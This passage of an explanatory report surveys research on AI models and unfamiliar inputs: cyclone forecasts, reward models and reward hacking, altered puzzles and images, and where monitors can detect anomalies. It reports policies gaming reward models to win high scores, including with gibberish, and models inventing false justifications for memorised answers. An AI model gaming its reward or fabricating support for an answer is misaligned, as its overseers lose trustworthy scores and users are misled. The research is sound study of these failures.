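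Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a day in 2023, shows the difference. The researchers made 255 forecasts with each version, using the five trained models and 51 slightly different starting states. With the full data or the control data, almost all the forecasts had Lee reaching Category 5, though about a day late. Without strong storms in training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. The model in effect predicted a moderate Category 3 storm with no sign of error, and agreement among the five trained models would have been falsely reassuring.

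The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began before the storm had passed the 988 limit, the storm strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening near the limit. When the storm was already beyond the limit, the model weakened it. Sun and colleagues describe this as a return toward the intensities in the training data. The denoiser for the values +1 and −1 behaved similarly when it moved an input of 5 back to 1. A few forecasts reached Category 5 pressures, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

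The problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. The version trained without strong storms was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

A check against physics would not have singled out the bad forecasts either. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the forces associated with the rotating wind. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong storms.

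### Where the model did generalize

The reduced training data still contained pressures below 988 hectopascals, in storms outside the tropics. These examples didn't help, probably because such storms work differently from tropical cyclones. They get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. The relationship between pressure and wind also differs.

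Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The researchers trained one version of the model without strong storms in the western Pacific and another without those in the North Atlantic. When tested on Category 5 storms in the ocean with the missing data, both versions forecast that every storm would intensify, and many forecasts went well below the Category 5 threshold. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, the results were about as good as with the full data. The model could therefore apply what it had learned to a new place if its training data included the same kind of event elsewhere.

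FourCastNet is an older model, and Sun and colleagues tested only one kind of extreme. They expect similar results for other AI weather models because these learn in much the same way, but they did not test this.

### How current forecasts perform

More recent tests have produced mixed results. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 study by Zhang and co-authors, which found that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

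Much of the earlier evidence concerned models that give a single forecast. Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer models that produce many possible forecasts, including GenCast and FGN from Google DeepMind. They used 178 tropical cyclones of hurricane strength to compare these models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. Among the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN forecast the location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90%, and GenCast did so for 78%.

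Both AI models still underestimated peak winds, especially in the first part of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The training data may partly explain this. Both models were trained first on ERA5, which also underestimates the strongest winds, and then on more accurate ECMWF data, but their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the earlier training on ERA5 still influences the models, but caution that the resemblance doesn't prove it.

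The weak storms were also internally consistent, with stronger winds accompanying lower pressure almost as closely as in the reference data (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, versus −0.88). A forecaster who checked only whether wind and pressure fit together would be unlikely to notice that both were too mild. Comparing the AI forecast with a physics-based one could reveal the difference, because the physics-based model does not learn storm intensities from the same record.

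FGN's success doesn't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet, because Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove strong storms from the training data. They also tested the models only on cyclones that occurred, so their results don't show how often the models predict storms that never form.

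## Do reward models score strange behaviour as if it were familiar?

Developers train a reward model on human or AI judgements to score another model's behaviour. They use the scores to choose among a language model's answers, or to train it to give answers that score higher. They can rarely check the scores against a real outcome, the way meteorologists can check a forecast against the storm a few days later. If a strange answer gets a high score, training on that score will produce more answers like it.

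### From comparisons to a score

Rating an answer separately on every aspect of helpfulness would be laborious. As *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains, developers instead collect comparisons, in which someone says which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted preference:

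P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% probability that people will prefer A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, this loss is 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient 2.7 times as large.

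The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a monitor can't conclude from one score alone that it is abnormal.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual design of a reward model. A language model reads the prompt and answer, and when it reaches the end of the text, it produces a list of features *h*. As in a classifier, the last layer weights the features and adds them up to give the reward, *r* = *W* · *h*.

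Suppose answers have only two features, correctness and polish, and the preferred answer in every training pair is one point better on both. With weights of (2,0), (1,1) or (0,2), the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and has an 88% predicted probability of being chosen, so the comparisons can't determine which weights are correct. With weights of (1,1), a correct but plain answer with features (3,0) scores 3, and so does a wrong but polished answer with features (0,3). The reward model returns only that score, which comes with no residual, like a classifier's label.

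### Three ways to score a strange answer

A reward model could score a strange answer on its familiar signs of quality, give it an uninformative score near some constant, or extrapolate to an extreme score. The evidence is best for the first possibility.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the prompts and answers in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The alterations include adding typing errors, paraphrasing the text, and putting meaningless phrases at the end. Ten leading reward models all became less accurate.

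The most informative change was to the mathematics test, where every correct solution had originally put its final number in a box and every wrong one had put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. Scores dropped sharply for the correct solutions and rose for the wrong ones, so the models had been relying partly on the box.

After some of the other changes, accuracy fell below 50%, which suggests that a misleading cue affected the scores. If the scores had only drifted toward a constant, the better answer would still have ranked first about half the time. But most of these inputs were only mildly unusual, so the test doesn't show how a model would score a very unfamiliar answer.

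Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. After this training, the changes reduced accuracy on reasoning questions by 15.8 percentage points instead of 20.7, and on ordinary conversations by 7.9 instead of 15.3. Accuracy on the unaltered questions fell slightly.

There is only indirect evidence that reward models drift toward an uninformative score on unfamiliar inputs. *RewardVerse* (2026) examined six reward models for generated video and found that most had scores that were confined to a narrow range or shifted away from human ratings. Two models scored most videos near the bottom of the scale, and two others scored many near the top. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that some video reward models give identical scores to many samples. These were ordinary test videos, so the results don't show that unfamiliar videos are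 especially likely to share a score.

Some classifiers revert to a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, and a reward model might too. That constant would depend on how the model was trained. For a model trained to predict numerical ratings, the best constant would be the average rating, which would make a strange answer look mediocre. For a model trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, every constant gives the same loss, so the comparisons don't determine whether the constant would look like a good score or a bad one.

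Reward models can give meaningless text extremely high scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find such text for one reward model. GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged 17.5, while two kinds of gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the higher-scoring set, every piece of gibberish outscored the GPT-5 answer it was compared with. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, so a good result on a benchmark of readable answers doesn't rule out such errors.

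Zhang and colleagues searched for these texts, and a random string of characters might score poorly. An extreme score can also have a familiar cause. In the two-feature example, an answer with no correctness and a polish of 30 would score 30, because the last layer adds up the features even if their values never occurred in training.

### Why optimization finds the errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is bad but scores higher than any good answer. The program will then choose a bad answer 9.5% of the time with 100 candidates, 63% with 1,000, and 99% with 5,000. The reward model is the same in each case, and a test on a few hundred random answers might well have missed the error.

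Reinforcement learning does the same more gradually. The language model writes answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a common form of this penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β*r*) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where *r* is the answer's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β = 1, an answer that originally appeared once in a million times would make up 77% of the output if every other answer scored 15 points lower.

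Developers call it *reward hacking* when a policy gets high scores without doing what they wanted. If the true quality of the answers falls while their scores keep rising, the usual term is *overoptimization*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small numerical example in which the score overrates outputs that are bad and initially rare. As optimization increases, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Most of the early gain comes from avoiding outputs that really are worse, and the later loss occurs once the overrated outputs become common.

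Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such curves in 2022. To avoid asking people about every answer, they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of human judgement and trained other reward models on comparisons it had labelled. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its answers had moved from the original model's, then declined. They also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple formula for its effect.

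Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

The argument treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The highest of *n* draws lies at most about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average, which limits how much the comparisons can help. In the simplest case, raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimization gains nothing more from the data and may exploit the reward model's errors.

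The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 of the gold model's preferences. They applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. For the smallest model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns diminish quickly but barely distinguishes between the two logarithmic formulas.

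The researchers also chose the *N* at which the gold score peaked. A developer without a gold model can't find this peak, because the reward model's own scores keep rising after it.

Other kinds of score have the same weakness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions and rewarded it for satisfying a written checklist. On a separate medical test, the policy's true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its checklist score climbed to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the score rewarded surface features of legal writing, such as citations. That score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero.

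Developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data includes some of the strange answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Disagreement among reward models

A reward model's score doesn't show whether the answer was unfamiliar, so several methods add a separate signal, such as disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. If three models score an answer 5, 5 and −1, their average is 3. A more conservative method can use the lowest score, −1, or reduce the average by a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

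But reward models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake, as the three thermometer models did. Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for errors by training a policy to find answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. It treats an answer as out-of-distribution if the models' disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. The search can find errors that random sampling would miss, but not those that both models share.

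*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever an ensemble disagrees or simulated human annotators give inconsistent ratings. This cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated grid worlds, but the experiments did not include language models. The method assumes that these two kinds of uncertainty limit the reward's error, which would be false if the whole ensemble and all the annotators shared a confident error.

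### Outliers in a compressed code

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for strange answers inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a latent representation and calculates the score from that alone. As in a variational autoencoder, training penalises representations that stray from a standard bell curve. This discourages the model from storing information that doesn't help predict people's preferences, such as an answer's length.

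To detect reward hacking, the researchers record the codes of answers written before reinforcement learning, then measure the Mahalanobis distance *d* of each new answer's code from them. If the original codes follow a bell curve, the researchers can calculate the probability *p* of a distance at least that large. For a code of two numbers, *p* is exp(−*d*²/2), which is 14% at a distance of 2 and 0.03% at a distance of 4. The program flags answers with *p* below a threshold such as 1%.

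During policy training with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose abruptly. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the original ones. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space did not reliably indicate hacking, so the test can't simply be added to an existing model.

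Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of policies trained in other ways. All the policies started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Compared with a policy trained using | Requests for help: win / tie / loss | Harmful requests: win / tie / loss |
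|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 60% / 29% / 11% | 66% / 28% / 6% |
| Ordinary reward model and KL penalty | 66% / 24% / 10% | 43% / 41% / 16% |
| Average score of an ensemble | 51% / 36% / 14% | 57% / 32% / 11% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 46% / 38% / 17% | 51% / 34% / 15% |
| InfoRM without the distance penalty | 28% / 48% / 24% | 39% / 45% / 16% |

The distance penalty added little to InfoRM's advantage on requests for help. It helped more on harmful requests, where InfoRM alone still allowed some reward hacking.

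In these experiments, GPT-4 both judged quality and detected hacking, using a list of known patterns for the detection, including excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. A new kind of hacking would not be on the list, so the experiments can't show whether it would also appear as an outlier. Compression also risks feature collapse, where a strange answer gets the same representation as a good one because the two differ only in information that the compression dropped.

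### Penalising features that are hard to predict

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, in effect give the reward model a residual. They train a small second network to predict the features in one of the reward model's internal layers, using only typical answers. On a typical answer the prediction should be close, and on a strange one it should be poor. Best-of-N then chooses the answer with the highest value of

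*r* − λ‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers trained the predictor on a language model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best *N* and at *N* = 512.

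| Basis of the choice | GSM8K: best / 512 | MATH-500: best / 512 | BigBench-Hard: best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

With 512 candidates on BigBench-Hard, the reward model chose a wrong answer more than 98% of the time. On both unfamiliar datasets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most predictable answer worked best.

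For one GSM8K problem, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was a long, step-by-step solution that mixed up two people in the question, reached the wrong number and ignored the required format. With the penalty, this answer fell to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first. Both cases fit the idea that reward models respond to familiar signs of quality, here the look of careful working. They also suggest that some of the penalty's benefit comes from recognising the expected format.

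The most accurate predictors had about half the error of the simpler ones but gave slightly worse results, with a best accuracy of about 80% instead of 82%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the predictors also being accurate on unfamiliar answers, which is the same problem as pass-through in an autoencoder. The choice of features mattered more. When the second network had to predict the output of a random network, the penalty brought accuracy at *N* = 512 to 74.9% at most, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's features.

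### Can caution make things worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can increase later reward hacking. They trained three versions of a language model on recorded preferences, with weak, medium and strong pressure to stay close to the original model. They then optimised each version against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked that version's accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of accumulated hacking damage was 31 for the least conservative version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most conservative.

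The evidence for this claim is weak:

- **Too few settings.** Three results can come in six orders, so a perfect increase would occur by chance one time in six. The reported significance of *p* < 0.05 is impossible with three points.
- **A second change.** The penalty during the later optimization also grew with the conservatism setting, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training.
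- **A doubtful explanation.** The paper attributes the damage to a loss of variety that pushes answers away from the reward models' training data. But variety was almost the same in all three versions, and the most conservative one gave answers closest to those data. The proof in the appendix also implies that variety should increase with conservatism.

In this experiment, ensemble disagreement was highest for the policy whose answers were closest to the training data, so distance and disagreement can rank the same policies in opposite orders. The experiment doesn't test penalised scores of the kind Yu and colleagues use, because it applied conservatism to the policy before optimization began.

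A more basic objection is that these penalties can penalise good answers for being unusual. Suppose a correct solution by an unfamiliar method has a reward of 3 and a prediction error of 2, while a routine solution has a reward of 2 and an error of 0.5. The unfamiliar solution scores higher at λ = 0.5 (2 against 1.75) but lower at λ = 1 (1 against 1.5). A wrong answer that exploited the reward model could have the same reward and error as the unfamiliar solution, and the two would then score the same at every value of λ.

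Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for rejecting better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty is more selective, but it lowers the score of any answer the predictor handles badly, whatever the reason. They tested it on problems with one correct answer, where typical answers are often right, so their results don't measure how much harm this does. The harm could be much greater in research or creative writing, where people may value an answer because it is new.

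Putting the novelty signal into the reward also weakens it as a check. A policy penalised for distant codes will learn to write answers whose codes look normal, whether or not the answers are good. A low share of outliers is therefore weaker evidence after such training than it would be for a policy that never trained against the test. Developers can instead keep the signal out of the reward and use it to stop training early, as Miao and colleagues suggest, or to choose which answers a person should read.

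## Do language, speech and vision models answer a familiar version of an altered input?

Reward models can score a strange answer by how closely it resembles good ones. Language models can make a similar mistake by answering an altered question as if it were the well-known one it resembles.

In a classic puzzle, three ants start at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edges. The task is to find the probability of a collision. The ants avoid one only if they all go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 equally likely combinations, so the answer is 3/4. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed the puzzle so that all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". Ants that all walk clockwise never meet head-on, so the answer becomes 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, the answer to the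 original puzzle.

Two of the replies described each ant as choosing between two directions, as if that were in the question. The third reached the same wrong answer but explicitly noted the change, which was to interpret the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

In another well-known puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should pick the lions, because they have starved to death. In the altered version, the lions have gone only three days without food and the fire is in a fireplace, which makes the fire room the safest. All three models still chose the lions. To support the usual answer, they falsely claimed that three days without food would have killed the lions or left them too weak to attack.

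### Recalled answers and other mistakes

PHANTOM RECALL has 25 classic puzzles and 149 manually written altered versions. The models solved almost all of the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 29.5%. Five small open models solved between 22% and 50%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

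A more careful prompt improved accuracy slightly, by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points on the open models. The prompt's instructions were to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, and check the answer against the original question. It also allowed the models to reply that information was missing.

A model can get an altered puzzle wrong by reasoning badly rather than by recalling the original answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split the open models' solutions into steps and labelled each step by whether its premise and its conclusion were correct. These labels show where a solution went wrong, but not how often the final answer was the stock answer to the original puzzle. The claim that recall causes most of the errors therefore rests mostly on examples. Some of the intended answers are also debatable, such as one that requires the solver to infer that a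 dog is bald.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) later measured the cause more directly in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation beyond counting the days. They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people.

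| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as having a trick when it had none. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, a reversal that general weakness at reasoning would not produce.

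The human scores don't show how well people notice a change to a riddle they have memorized. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so most participants had no remembered solution to rely on.

### Counting legs on a five-legged dog

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a third leg to birds and a fifth leg to dogs and other mammals, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. They then asked the models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had.

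Five leading models of the time answered every question about unaltered images correctly. They averaged 17% on the altered images, and only 2% on those that changed animals' legs. About three-quarters of all their answers on altered images would have been right for the familiar version.

Two of the models answered every question five times. On average, they repeated their most common answer 93% of the time and reported 91% confidence, but they were right only 18% of the time. A monitor that relied on stated confidence or on disagreement between runs would have treated these answers as safe.

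Changing the prompt made little difference here too. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. In a further test, the researchers showed two models a labelled example of a five-legged animal and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 improved from 9.5% to 60.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached only 8.3%, and some of its replies questioned whether the labels were correct.

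Removing the background from the images more than doubled average accuracy, to 38%. The background evidently helps a model recognise the subject, which then leads it to give the usual count.

### Did the models miss the change or override it?

A model might give the usual count because its image encoder didn't detect the extra leg, or because a strong prior outweighed what the encoder detected. To separate these explanations, Vo and colleagues took the internal activations of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, at several stages. They trained simple classifiers on these activations to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. As a control, they repeated the test with plain rectangles, for which no number is usual. Guessing would score 50%.

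| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The information was therefore present all the way to the last layer, yet the model answered "four" for more than 99% of the five-legged animals. This is good evidence for overriding, with two reservations. The five-legged pictures had probably been through an extra editing step, so the classifiers may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg. The model also did poorly on rectangles, so the failure is partly due to poor counting and not only to the prior.

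Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models and 554 pairs of images. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" hardly changed the results, so the picture itself must have triggered the usual count. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points.

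They also looked at attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. In two models they examined, attention to the relevant parts of the picture was higher when the answer was correct. Artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. This gain is small, especially since they chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Most of the errors remained even when they directed the model to the right part of the picture.

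Training a model to locate objects works much better. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters, has a counting mode that lists the position of each object. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, the researchers used the length of this list as the count, and Moondream scored 74% on the altered animals, compared with 2% for the five leading models. Instructing those leading models to locate each leg before counting raised their score only to 2.8%. A person can also check the listed positions against the picture, because a leg the model missed will have no point on it.

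### Which failures have shrunk?

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 31% on the same altered images. It counted the pieces on altered chessboards with 85% accuracy, twice that of o3, but counted animals' legs with only 5% accuracy.

*The Riddle Riddle* includes two generations of Gemini Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the two largest drops in accuracy between original and altered riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and answered 91% correctly overall. But Claude Opus 4.6, also a recent model, had the other large drop, and every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro treated more than a third of the altered riddles as trick questions.

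*CounterCount* tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 from 2026. Average accuracy was 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered images gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two much smaller open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8, scored higher on the altered images, at 64.6% and 62.1%. A high score on normal images doesn't show that a model counted, because remembering the usual count would give the same answer.

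These averages are far above the 2% for animals' legs in 2025, but the difference doesn't measure progress. *CounterCount* covers many more subjects, and its main test offers four answers to choose from, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

The models also gave the usual count more often when the researchers had removed a part, such as one of a dog's legs (64–67% of the time), than when they had added parts (22–36%). An extra leg is visible and conflicts with the prior, while a missing leg leaves only a gap, which generative models are good at filling. This matters for inspections that look for missing parts, such as bolts.

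Both 2026 tests switched off the models' extended reasoning, so they don't show how these systems perform when they can work through a problem first. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed and failed only 3 that GPT-4o solved, which suggests that reasoning helps with text, although the two models also differ in other ways. Reasoning has helped less with images. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four open models, the models gained 3.8 points.

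### Invented speech and tidied text

Speech recognition systems also combine evidence from the input with learned expectations, and silence provides very little evidence. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) reported that about 1% of the study's transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% for other speakers. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses, which are typical of aphasia. The transcripts date from 2023, so the rates may not hold for newer systems. But the difference between the groups shows how an average can hide a greater risk for people whose speech is less like the training data.

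A system can also tidy up words that someone actually said. Leaving out hesitations and repeated words improves the minutes of a meeting, but it would remove what a speech therapist wants to study. Similarly, if a handwritten note says "recieve 50 mg" and the usual dose is 5 mg, correcting the spelling helps the reader, but changing 50 to 5 could either correct a dangerous slip or conceal what the doctor ordered. The clean transcript looks equally trustworthy in both cases, as the pages from the Xerox copiers did.

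The program makes such a correction safe by reporting it. Editors have long printed the original word beside their own, or marked an apparent error and left it in place. A transcript that does this preserves the difference between the original and the corrected version, so anyone who doubts a correction can undo it.

### Guessing what the user meant

Models shouldn't have to take every input literally, because people make typing errors and often intend the likeliest reading of an odd sentence. Someone who typed the strange instruction "Randomly pick the clockwise direction" may well have wanted the ordinary ant puzzle.

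If 100 people send that question and 90 of them meant the original, a model that answers 3/4 without comment helps 90 people and misleads 10, which is far better than answering 0 without comment. It could help all 100 by adding one sentence saying that 3/4 assumes each ant chooses at random and that the answer is 0 if they all go clockwise. Doing this for every trivial slip would be tiresome, so the extra sentence is best kept for cases where the two readings lead to different answers.

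This defence hardly applies to the altered pictures. If someone asks how many legs the animal in a photograph has, they want to know about that animal, and the models kept giving the usual number even when told to rely on the image alone.

People also miss alterations. When Vo and colleagues showed participants the altered animals for a fifth of a second, half the answers were correct and a third gave the usual number of legs. With two seconds, accuracy rose to 94%. People evidently start from a similar expectation but correct it when they have time to look. In *CounterCount*, people reached 97.5% on altered images, though this figure comes from majority votes among 25 viewers, which hide individual mistakes. A warning that some images were altered made almost no difference to people but raised the models' average by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

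### Do models point out a problem without being asked?

If reporting a change makes it safe, models need to mention problems without being asked. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, planted errors in questions about images. One question referred to "only four rings" in a picture of eight. The researchers asked ten models each question twice, once as written and once with a request to check the premises for errors. The table shows the share of errors that each of four models pointed out.

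| Model | Without a request | With a request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| Grok 3 | 15.1% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0% | 57.7% |

The models could therefore detect many errors that they normally passed over. They were best at spotting faulty reasoning in the question, which Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out unasked in 51% of cases, compared with only 13% for contradictory conditions. The gap between the columns may overstate how much the request helps, because every question in the set contained an error and a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how many sound questions the same request would lead a model to reject. These are again models from 2025, and newer ones may point out more errors unasked.

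In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), Cetoli altered the models' own words instead of the user's. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" it wrote with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

A reader could usually see the effect of the tampering. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repeated themselves or kept returning to the odd word. A smaller share, ranging from 1% to 46%, explicitly remarked on an out-of-place word, and fewer than one in a thousand replies stated that a word had been replaced.

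Some replies corrected the altered word without explaining it. One began with "Canoeberra" and then changed it to "Canberra". Others wrongly explained the alteration as an ordinary mistake. After the program had inserted "doormat" into an answer about the alphabet, the model attributed the word to a typing error in the user's question. In another reply, the model apologised for its own mistake. So even when a model reports a problem, its explanation can follow familiar patterns, just as its answers to the altered puzzles did. Typing errors are common in training text, unlike programs that swap words mid-sentence.

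Cetoli also measured *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each word it writes. After a replacement, average surprisal over the next eight tokens (words or parts of words) was higher than in an untampered answer for all 19 models. The rise ranged from 0.06 to 0.54, so the typical token became 6% to 42% less probable. The size of the rise didn't match how often a model remarked on the odd word. Mistral-Small-24B had the second-largest rise but remarked on the word in only 3% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, which did so most often, had a rise less than half as large. A monitor that reads a model's internal states might use such a signal. But these results don't show that surprisal would reliably expose a single altered word, because they are averages over thousands of trials and part of the rise may reflect how hard it is to continue a garbled sentence.

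## Where must a monitor look to see what a model has hidden?

A language model's internal numbers can carry traces of an altered word that don't appear in its reply. Each processing step can erase differences between inputs, and later steps can't restore them, so what a monitor can detect depends partly on where in the system it reads.

### The information limit

A monitor that reads only the output cannot distinguish between two inputs that produce the same output. The thermometer model returns (2,2) for both (3,1) and (2,2), so if such a monitor flags the faulty reading, it will also flag the good one.

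In most systems the outputs for normal and anomalous inputs overlap only partly. *Total variation distance* (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. If *P* is the distribution of normal cases and *Q* that of anomalies, then

TV = max over *A* of |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|,

where *A* is any set of cases that a detector might flag. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

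Suppose half the cases are normal and half anomalous. If a detector flags the set *A*, it correctly classifies a share *Q*(*A*) of the anomalies and 1 − *P*(*A*) of the normal cases. Its accuracy is the average of these shares, (1 + *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*))/2, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

Processing can't increase total variation distance (TV), a result called the *data-processing inequality*. This is because a monitor with the input could run the same processing and then apply any rule for flagging outputs. If processing cuts TV from 0.9 to 0.2, the best accuracy any monitor can reach falls from 95% with the input to 60% with only the output.

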